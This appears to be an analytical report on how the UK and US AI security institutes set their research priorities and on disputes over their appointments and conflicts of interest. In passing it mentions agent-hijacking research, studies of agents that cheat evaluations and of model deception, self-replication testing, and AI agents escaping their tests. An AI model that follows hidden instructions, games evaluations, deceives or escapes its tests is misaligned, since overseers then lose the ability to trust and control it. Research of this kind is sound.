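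Ministers adopted the project as their own. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the OpenAI and Microsoft money at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented alignment as a way to build public trust in technology that would bring jobs and better public services. This argument for the research was more political than Irving's, and it came after the institute had built the team.

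None of this could have happened without ministers' consent. Irving told the podcast that the institute adjusts to ministers' priorities, but that it can work on what it thinks important because the government cares about the same risks. As a serving official, he was unlikely to complain about ministers in public. But if he was right, staff and ministers mostly agreed, and where they agreed, the dates cannot show who set the priorities.

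Irving and several of his colleagues have since left to found Resolution. If staff set the priorities, alignment research at the AI Security Institute should now decline. In autumn 2026 the institute still listed alignment among the solutions it was working on. It is too early to tell whether the research will decline, because the grants the institute has already awarded will probably support outside work for some time.

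### What "Security" changed in Britain

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained it ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah's committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought the change would match what the public expected of such a body, and argued that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI without dealing with these dangers.

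The letter gave the institute two new jobs. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crime and security, and the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The founding paper had already covered open-source models, so the letter's main addition was its emphasis on where a model came from. Kyle told Parliament that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that the government needed to scrutinise models from every country.

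Kyle also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech at the institute. His department would handle those subjects through a competition for technical solutions to discrimination and its work on AI assurance. He kept the risk of losing control of AI in the institute's work, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that models themselves, as well as the people misusing them, might become a danger.

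In his written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle described all this as "the priorities they have always focussed on". That seems inconsistent with the founding paper, which promised tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. It fits better with Hogarth's narrower description of societal impacts a year before the renaming. Kyle may have been formalising a choice the institute had already made.

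The renaming is a good test of who set the priorities, because ministers changed their instruction to the institute while its leaders stayed. Hogarth, Leung, Irving and Summerfield were all in post before and after it, and Ollie Ilott remained director until that summer. Any quick change in the work should therefore be due to ministers.

Ministers clearly set some of the priorities. Kyle created the criminal misuse team, and staff followed the instruction to look at models from everywhere. The institute's research on hacking found that the open Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

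Existing research continued, however. Kyle's letter did not mention persuasion, but the third persuasion experiment used a model dated 27 March 2025, so it must have taken place after the renaming. The report on chatbots and voters appeared seven months after Kyle ruled out freedom of speech as a focus, although studying whether chatbots mislead people is different from policing speech. The Alignment Team presented its plans two months after the renaming, and the fund followed three months later.

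Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Irving for the podcast, told him that the institute's official publications matched the views of leading AI safety thinkers remarkably closely. He saw no big shift towards what he called more mundane concerns, such as fairness. Labenz approves of the AI safety agenda and so may be biased, but his impression is consistent with the timeline. When the institute was renamed, it added work on crime and foreign models but kept the subjects that its senior researchers had chosen.

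### What the American renamings changed

The American change of June 2025, which NIST described as a plan to "reform" the institute, went further. By March 2026 the centre had five areas of focus: helping American AI spread through the economy, winning support for it abroad, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy it securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Loss of control does not appear in any of the five.

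The more detailed instructions came in the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. At the March 2026 briefing NIST matched the agency's work, including the institute's, to the plan:

| Action Plan task | What NIST reported by March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build and maintain national security evaluations | Cyber, chemical and biological tests, with a taskforce from other agencies |
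| Study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | A DeepSeek report and an item on how its models advance party narratives |
| Develop the science of measuring AI | Tests of attacks on AI agents, and research on agents that cheat in evaluations |
| Publish guidelines so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations | Draft guidance on automated tests |
| Create security standards for AI data centres | A planned workshop and a review of gaps in existing standards |
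| Remove misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework | A revised framework still to come |

The table may overstate the government's control, because NIST prepared the briefing for a committee that oversees it and had good reason to show that it was following the plan. The institute published its first experiments on attacking agents in January 2025, five months before the renaming and six before the plan. They examined hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a file, so that the agent follows them.

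The institute kept working on hijacking and used that work to answer one of the new administration's questions. It built a system that generates attacks, then keeps and refines the most effective ones, to measure how much effort an attacker needs to break a model. Using this system, the institute reported that Chinese models were more vulnerable than American ones. The method grew out of research the staff already had under way, and the comparison with China served the new mandate.

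The research on cheating is similar, because alignment researchers have worried about reward hacking for years. In its briefing, NIST listed the work under the security of AI agents and the science of evaluation. Staff can keep pursuing an interest if they can describe it in terms their superiors favor, so it is difficult to tell from titles alone how much a research agenda has changed.

The assessments of Chinese models are the clearest effect of the mandate. The plan included a directive to study these models, and reports on DeepSeek followed. The institute's assessments from the summer of 2026 were also all of Chinese models. This focus continued after Raman took over from Fall in July, which is what one would expect if somebody above the director had chosen the subject.

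A task in the mandate may still not get done. Khanna, for example, complained about the missing work on censorship and propaganda. Staff may have run out of time, thought the tests were weak, or followed an unpublished instruction.

The American renaming is much harder to use as a test because the staff changed too. Kelly had left four months earlier, and of the seven founding leaders, only Christiano clearly still worked there in 2026. NIST has not published staff lists from before and after June 2025, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people stayed.

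The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed little besides the wording. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's general page about AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September, a day after Trump signed the order. Reuters was using the institute's new name by 12 October.

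The mandate NIST now publishes opens with the same sentence as the June 2025 version, except that "SI" replaces "AI". Work on chemical risks also continued, and Scale AI released its chemistry benchmark with the institute in October. The reported plan to put senior staff under the White House is a separate decision, though it could affect research more than the new name does.

### Access, security agencies and what can be measured

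Staff and ministers have little influence over some research choices, because companies decide how much of an unreleased model testers see and for how long. The American institute's agreements with three frontier labs gave it privileged access to models before and after release, and waived the terms of service so that testers could try to break the models' safeguards. An institute without such a waiver might have to avoid that research, even if its staff wanted to do it.

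In Britain, Irving told Cognitive Revolution that the time allowed with unreleased models was always something of a problem. The institute runs some biology tests in a real laboratory, where people do experiments with a model's advice. These take too long to finish before a release, so it runs them separately and uses the results to check its quicker tests. It has also been moving from short tests just before release towards longer research collaborations with the labs. A team that studies how to detect deception in models does much of its research on open models because it can examine them however it likes.

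Research on persuasion and alignment needed much less help from companies. Hackenburg and colleagues could use models that were already on sale or free to download, although they could not retrain many of the closed ones and so could not use one of their methods on those. A theorist working on debate needs no lab's permission. The British recruits' influence is easiest to see in these two areas, perhaps partly because companies had the least say in them.

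Security agencies probably also influenced the priorities. Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks appear in Hogarth's testing plans under a Conservative government, in Kyle's letter under a Labour one, and in the American mandate under Trump. Staff with very different backgrounds have worked on them throughout. Kyle's letter also named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a partner in assessing AI's dual-use scientific abilities and the National Cyber Security Centre as a source of expertise. But the AI safety community wanted tests for the same dangers, so the persistence of these priorities doesn't show which group was responsible.

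Staff can also influence what officials ask for. Irving said that national security officials generally accept that longer-term AI risks exist but have other risks "on fire right now". Some of the institute's partners doubted the case for loss of control, and two of its teams were testing what makes models misbehave, partly to give those partners better evidence. If that work persuades security officials to ask for more of it, the request will look like outside demand even though the institute's own work prompted it.

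What the institutes can measure also affects what they study. A hacking exercise either succeeds or fails, and a survey can detect a shift in opinion of a few points, but loss of control is much harder to measure. The American mandate favours measurable risks by directing the institute to "demonstrable risks". Persuasion researchers first studied stated opinions and only later tested behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well.

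Measurement cannot explain why governments turned away from bias, however. Researchers have measured biased outputs for years, and testing for them needs no secret information and little special access. Britain ruled out bias as a focus for the institute in February 2025, and five months later the Trump administration told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. Of the recorded choices, these look most like politicians' decisions, though the British researchers' interests had probably already shifted.

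Neither institute publishes how many researchers or how much computing power it gives each subject, so work on a subject could shrink to almost nothing without any public document showing it. The proposals that ministers or managers turned down are not public either. Both sets of records would be better evidence of who set the priorities than announcements are.

The best comparison is between Irving and Christiano, who joined different institutes in 2024. They had written early AI safety papers together at OpenAI, where Irving called Christiano his favourite collaborator. Irving's institute now has an Alignment Team and a fund that has awarded £27 million, more than three times the American institute's annual appropriation, though companies and other governments have contributed to the fund. If recruits' own agendas determined the research, the two programmes should look more alike, but Christiano's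 institute has no alignment team. The difference probably comes from money and what each government allowed, although Christiano may also have wanted to concentrate on evaluations, which Gina Raimondo hired him to do.

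## How outsiders judged the appointments

Critics of the institutes made three main complaints. Some thought that recruits from the AI safety community would bring an ideology into government. Others distrusted people who had worked for AI companies or invested in them. By 2026 many worried less about the staff than about the politicians above them. The evidence for these complaints varies a lot in quality, and some of the weakest is for the most dramatic accusation, that government scientists threatened to quit over one appointment.

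### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign because the US institute was about to hire Paul Christiano. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had reportedly chosen him herself. One source alleged that officials had rushed his hiring and that nobody had known about it until that day. Employees reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should be a priority, would compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity".

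VentureBeat's story relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", both anonymous, and did not say that either worked at NIST. It also didn't say how many people had threatened to leave, so it could have been describing a broad rebellion or one or two unhappy scientists. There was no letter and no named employee. But a source inside a small agency has good reason to hide where they work, so the vagueness does not show that the story was false.

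No NIST staff publicly resigned after Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment in April. Ars Technica reported that it looked for statements from staff who were thinking of leaving and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so somebody may have left quietly. Some NIST scientists were probably uneasy about Christiano, but nobody has shown that there was a revolt.

The unease is understandable, because NIST's scientists specialize in measurement and Christiano was known for probability estimates that were not based on measurements. In a blog post, he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future in that time. He said the figures were a way to communicate his beliefs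 and did not come from a calibrated model. Timnit Gebru, who founded an independent AI research institute after Google fired her from its AI ethics team, accused him of making up random numbers.

Some critics misreported Christiano's estimates. The Daily Beast wrote that he saw the odds of AI eradicating humanity as a coin flip. His 46% estimate also covered futures in which people survive but lose control of their destiny, and he put the chance of most people dying at less than half that. Christiano was partly to blame for the confusion, since he had also spoken on a podcast of a "50-50 chance of doom".

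Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment, telling VentureBeat that he was "extremely qualified" for tasks that President Biden's executive order had given the institute, such as testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also thought that the order's tight deadlines required fast hiring. But he said he understood why NIST scientists would be apprehensive about a programme to evaluate hypothetical risks, and that Raimondo should reconsider if one appointment was going to cause the agency's best people to leave.

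Christiano's record as a tester also counts in his favour. In 2023 his Alignment Research Center helped test whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replicate itself, and concluded that the model was ineffective at this. A group determined to find danger could have presented the result differently, although GPT-4 was so far from succeeding that it took little courage to say so. Christiano had also argued that it was defensible for companies to keep developing AI if they had a good enough plan to detect and respond to growing risks.

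Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of what she calls AI doomerism, blamed the executive order more than Paul Christiano. She told Ars Technica that the underlying problem was that the order had directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios." If she was right, a different head of AI safety would have had the same job.

When the Commerce Department announced the appointment, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, welcomed Christiano and the other new leaders, saying they would help establish the "measurement science" of AI safety. This is weak evidence of opinion inside the agency, because she could hardly criticise the commerce secretary's choice in a press release. Stronger evidence is that Christiano reportedly still had the job in July 2026, more than two years later, under a president whose advisers disliked effective altruism, the movement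 he came from. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, had accused Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, of spending "propaganda money" to make Americans fear AI.

### Effective altruism, RAND and the British Taskforce

Members of Congress had already made a related complaint, with better evidence. On 2 November 2023, NIST staff told aides on the House science committee that the agency intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session about the institute two weeks later, or when it briefed the committee's staff on 11 December. On 14 December, six committee members, including the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST to complain.

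The lawmakers did not name the groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as the RAND Corporation, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy specialist at a large technology company. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Its senior staff had also contributed heavily to the executive order that gave NIST the work, so RAND stood to gain from a policy it had helped write. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about the grant. The policy specialist's employer may have had its own reasons to want less attention to catastrophic risk.

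Part of the lawmakers' complaint was about procedure and would have applied equally to a grant for a university laboratory. They wanted NIST to hold AI safety research to the same standards as other federal science, and cited a RAND report on AI and biological risk that had not been peer reviewed. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. A fair competition would have answered the procedural complaint but not the objection to RAND's funding, because many of the groups with relevant experience had similar donors. RAND later agreed to share benchmarks and data with the institute, but this was not a grant.

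A similar charge appeared in Britain two days before the Bletchley summit. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) presented research by The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, on four people connected with the Taskforce.

| Person | Role | Ties the article described |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Researcher | About $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies; helped to win a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research centre |
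| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Advised Open Philanthropy, and lived with its executive director, when it gave $30 million to his then employer, OpenAI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Mila received about $10 million from Google in three grants from 2016 to 2022 |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | The founders of DeepMind had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First |

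Ties like these worry people who call the AI safety community insular. Holden Karnofsky, the executive director Christiano had lived with, had since become an adviser to Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which was working with the Taskforce. DSIT did not respond to The Citizens' questions.

The evidence was narrower than the conclusion that an elite group might sideline public safety for private gain. Three of the four people sat on an advisory board that did not run tests, and Krueger left after six months. If his $2.3 million was research funding, it probably paid mostly for students and equipment, so it is better evidence of who funded his field than of a private interest. Two of the four cases were about Google money rather than effective altruism. The Citizens connected these to the other two by arguing that warnings of future doom help large companies because they distract from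 present harms and discourage new competitors.

### The removal of Collin Burns

The Trump administration chose Collin Burns to head the US institute in April 2026 and dropped him within days. The Washington Post and the Commerce Department gave different accounts of why he did not stay. This report relies on MeriTalk and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* for the Post's account. A department official gave the other version to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, and Mitchell (2026) reported it in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

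| | Washington Post | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's position | Director, for four days | Chosen as director but still onboarding |
| What happened | Officials asked him to resign | The department selected Chris Fall instead |
| Reason | The White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic | None, except that it had "decided to move in a different direction" |

The accounts of Burns's status are easy to reconcile, since someone in their first week has usually started the job without finishing the paperwork. The Daily Signal seems to have thought the distinction mattered, because it changed its article, which had first said that he would leave the institute. The bigger difference is over the reason, which Commerce did not give. The statement that Mitchell quoted did not contradict the one the Post gave.

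The timing makes the Post's explanation plausible. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the company a supply chain risk. But the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the same time, so the government was not united. An official at Commerce could have seen Burns as the best-qualified candidate while someone at the White House saw him as a recruit from a hostile company.

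This was an unusual conflict of interest. People normally worry that a tester will go easy on a former employer, and a government can reduce that risk by making the tester sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the company. The department did not tell Mitchell that it had considered either step. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but none of the accounts gives that as a reason for removing him. The objection seems to have been to Anthropic, with which the administration was quarrelling, rather than to industry experience in general. The company's critics in government may also have feared that Burns would share its views about how the state should use AI.

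### Investors and former lab staff

Britain handled a stronger financial conflict without removing anyone. When the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth in June 2023, it announced that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT) or tools to make them safe. That September, a House of Lords committee asked what he had agreed to. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, had signed a statement of the terms with him, but she told the committee that it was commercially sensitive and that she would not publish it (Munby, 2023).

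The main terms did come out. They appear in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register last updated in February 2025.

| Company | Within the Taskforce's scope? | What Hogarth did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Conjecture | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Lakera | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Stability AI | Yes | Arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares |
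| Faculty | No | Sold his shares anyway |

He sold the shares at what they had been worth in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value, including any caused by his own decisions. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses.

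Hogarth is still a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He takes no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, but this rule doesn't cover cases where he is a minority passive investor through a fund. Such an interest is much smaller than a personal stake in Anthropic. The decision to exclude Faculty from the scope is harder to understand, since the company was one of the Taskforce's 11 partners by October 2023. Clifford had owned shares in Faculty too, but has since sold them all, according to the interests he declared to the UK government. Someone later made a freedom of information request for the full declarations of Clifford and another Faculty shareholder with an official role, and the UK government published the request.

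The two men's declarations overlap in other ways. Hogarth chairs Phasecraft, a quantum software company, and Clifford has invested in it. Clifford has also invested in Plural Platform, a fund that appears to belong to Hogarth's firm. None of this breaks a rule, and Phasecraft does not build frontier AI. But a chair and vice-chair who share investments are no more independent of each other than two researchers with the same donor.

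Such safeguards did not satisfy MPs when Clifford later joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chairman of ARIA, which has a commercial licence with Anthropic. The business department had reviewed the overlap and approved measures to manage it, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Officials thought it was enough for him to step aside from some decisions. After Chi Onwurah objected, Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days into the new job, although ministers asked him to stay until 6 November. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

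The loyalties of ordinary testers are harder to check than those of a chairman, because nobody publishes registers of their interests. The best available evidence is what they have found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, note that the UK institute discovered dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly credited it with some of them. Hiring former lab employees has therefore not stopped the institute from finding faults in the labs' models.

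Labs welcome reports of vulnerabilities they can fix before launch, so a tester's loyalty to a lab would matter more if the evidence pointed towards delaying a profitable model. Such advice might never become public. People who leave a lab don't always remain fond of it, though. On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

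Staffing is only one source of the institute's dependence on the labs. Computer Weekly reported that when the UK government renamed the institute in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contributed a supportive quotation about how AI could transform public services. The government was seeking Anthropic's help with public services while the institute was testing the company's models. An institute staffed entirely by career officials would have had to manage the same relationship.

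### Political control

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, thought the US institute had been political before he took charge of it. When he renamed it in 2025, he said people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", as Mitchell reported. His critics, by contrast, now say the White House might tone down the institute's findings.

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such bodies. In 2024, her colleague Kaushik had similarly wanted Commerce to ensure that appointments stayed true to NIST's scientific mission. The federation was concerned then about one researcher's beliefs, and two years later about the influence of the White House.

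Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed a finding. That would be hard to do from outside, because the institute no longer publishes reports on individual American models. The closer link to the president has not brought the institute more money so far, since its allocation was still $10 million a year in November.

The Associated Press compared the institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. That agency can act on what it finds. In September, Trump instead asked AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. Even if the institute's scientists were entirely independent, they might have no influence on whether a company followed the pact.

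British critics in 2026 mostly worried that the UK's AI Security Institute had too little power. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as their AI agents grew more powerful, but thought its position was becoming delicate as calls for regulation grew louder. A month earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*), a description the existing institute plainly did not meet.

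In September the White House showed how weak the institute's position was by asking the frontier labs to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite Politico's report of the request, say the institute regained access after 17 days. Recruits from OpenAI or DeepMind could do little about this, because the labs were responding to their own government.

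MPs on Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view of the institute in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. They praised its "invaluable work", which they attributed to voluntary cooperation and its ability to recruit talented people, and wanted the government to protect both. But they pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a company will share a model, report an incident or act when the institute's assessment is worse than the company's own. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including no statutory access to models and no power to stop a release.

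The committee also wanted the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. This differs from the American critics' demand to keep politicians away from test results, but the two are compatible because the MPs want elected politicians to take responsibility for what happens after the tests. An institute can inform those decisions only if it cooperates with Parliament. The British institute had been slow to answer Byrne's request for a meeting, but on 13 October it gave evidence to his committee alongside senior officials.

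Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, suggest instead that the institute rely less on early access and help build a British industry that tests and certifies AI. They also warn it against becoming a research funder, although its Alignment Project already pays for outside research. They argue that its technical staff are its most important asset and could easily be overstretched.

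### Who trusted the institutes

The most obvious sign of trust in the institutes is that frontier labs have given them unreleased models. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly reached agreements for the US institute to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had also agreed to help it develop guidelines. Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not, Fortune (2025) reported, but xAI signed a testing agreement in May 2026.

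Companies also have other motives. A government test can reveal a flaw before criminals find it, and a good relationship with a voluntary institute may make a binding law seem less necessary. OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to give the US institute more money and support. This suggests it valued the institute's work, but a company that simply preferred a helpful tester to a strict regulator might make the same request.

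Foreign governments have shown their confidence by copying the British model. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Adopting it is a serious commitment, since users must learn it and rely on it for their own results. But trust between testers did not bind their governments, as the White House's request to the labs in September showed.

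Legislators' support is more informative because some of them had been critics. Jay Obernolte sponsored the House bill on the US institute, and Lofgren said she would have supported his amendment to enlarge its budget. Both had signed the 2023 letter about NIST's grants. Their support was consistent with that letter, which asked for open competition and good science, not for NIST to stop working on AI safety. The institute also had early support from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, who announced up to $10 million for it on the day VentureBeat reported the dispute over Christiano.

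Support has also come from outside the AI safety community. When mass dismissals threatened the US institute in February 2025, Alexandra Reeve Givens argued in Fortune that closing it would not make American companies more competitive and would undermine efforts to make AI safe and effective. Givens runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on privacy and free expression.

Scientific opinion is harder to measure. The journal *Science* published the UK institute's persuasion study, so independent reviewers thought at least that study was sound. Evaluators' use of Inspect is probably better evidence than citation counts, because researchers also cite papers to criticise them. Good Ancestors found enthusiasm in its poll about Australia's institute, but this is weak evidence because the institute had not yet opened and many respondents belonged to the field from which it hoped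 to recruit.

### Whether outside hires answered the charge of insularity

The UK institute hired many people without obvious ties to the AI safety community. Its directors came from government, and two of its research leaders from Oxford. A prominent criticism in 2023 was that effective altruists were running British AI policy. Parliamentary criticism in 2026 was instead about legal powers, conflicts of interest and accountability. Hiring more widely may have helped to change the criticism, though AI agents escaping from their tests in 2026 also made the safety community's fears seem less eccentric.

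People from industry were then accused of insularity too. The Next Web remarked that customer, supplier and policymaker were often "the same small group of people". Clifford helped to build the Taskforce and now works for Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set it up, has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. Between 2023 and 2026, critics' concern shifted from the same few donors having funded the people assessing AI to the same few companies later employing them.

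In the United States, critics attacked Christiano for his beliefs, and the White House reportedly removed Burns because of his former employer. Fall and Arvind Raman, the heads who followed, had neither problem, but outsiders worried that the White House was running the institute under them. A leader without allies in the labs or the AI safety community may find it harder to resist political pressure, although the White House was tightening its control anyway when Fall and Raman took over.

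Measures other than hiring have dealt with some of the complaints more directly. Hogarth sold his shares at their old price, which removed most of his financial conflict, and the public register let outsiders check the terms. A grant competition would have answered half of Congress's objections to the RAND plan. If senior testers published declarations of interest, as members of the EU's scientific panel already do, people could better judge whether former lab staff can be fair to their old employers.

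None of these measures addresses the deeper objection, that people who share assumptions about AI will keep choosing the same questions. A recruit from GCHQ or Google DeepMind may be just as convinced as one from a safety nonprofit that cyberattacks and loss of control matter most. The institutes would have answered this objection better by giving lasting influence to researchers who doubted that priority. Rumman Chowdhury was the best-known such researcher in Britain. In December 2023, two months after joining the institute, she told Politico that people were wrapping "ideological and political perspectives" in scientific language to control what AI governance meant. She had left by the following February.
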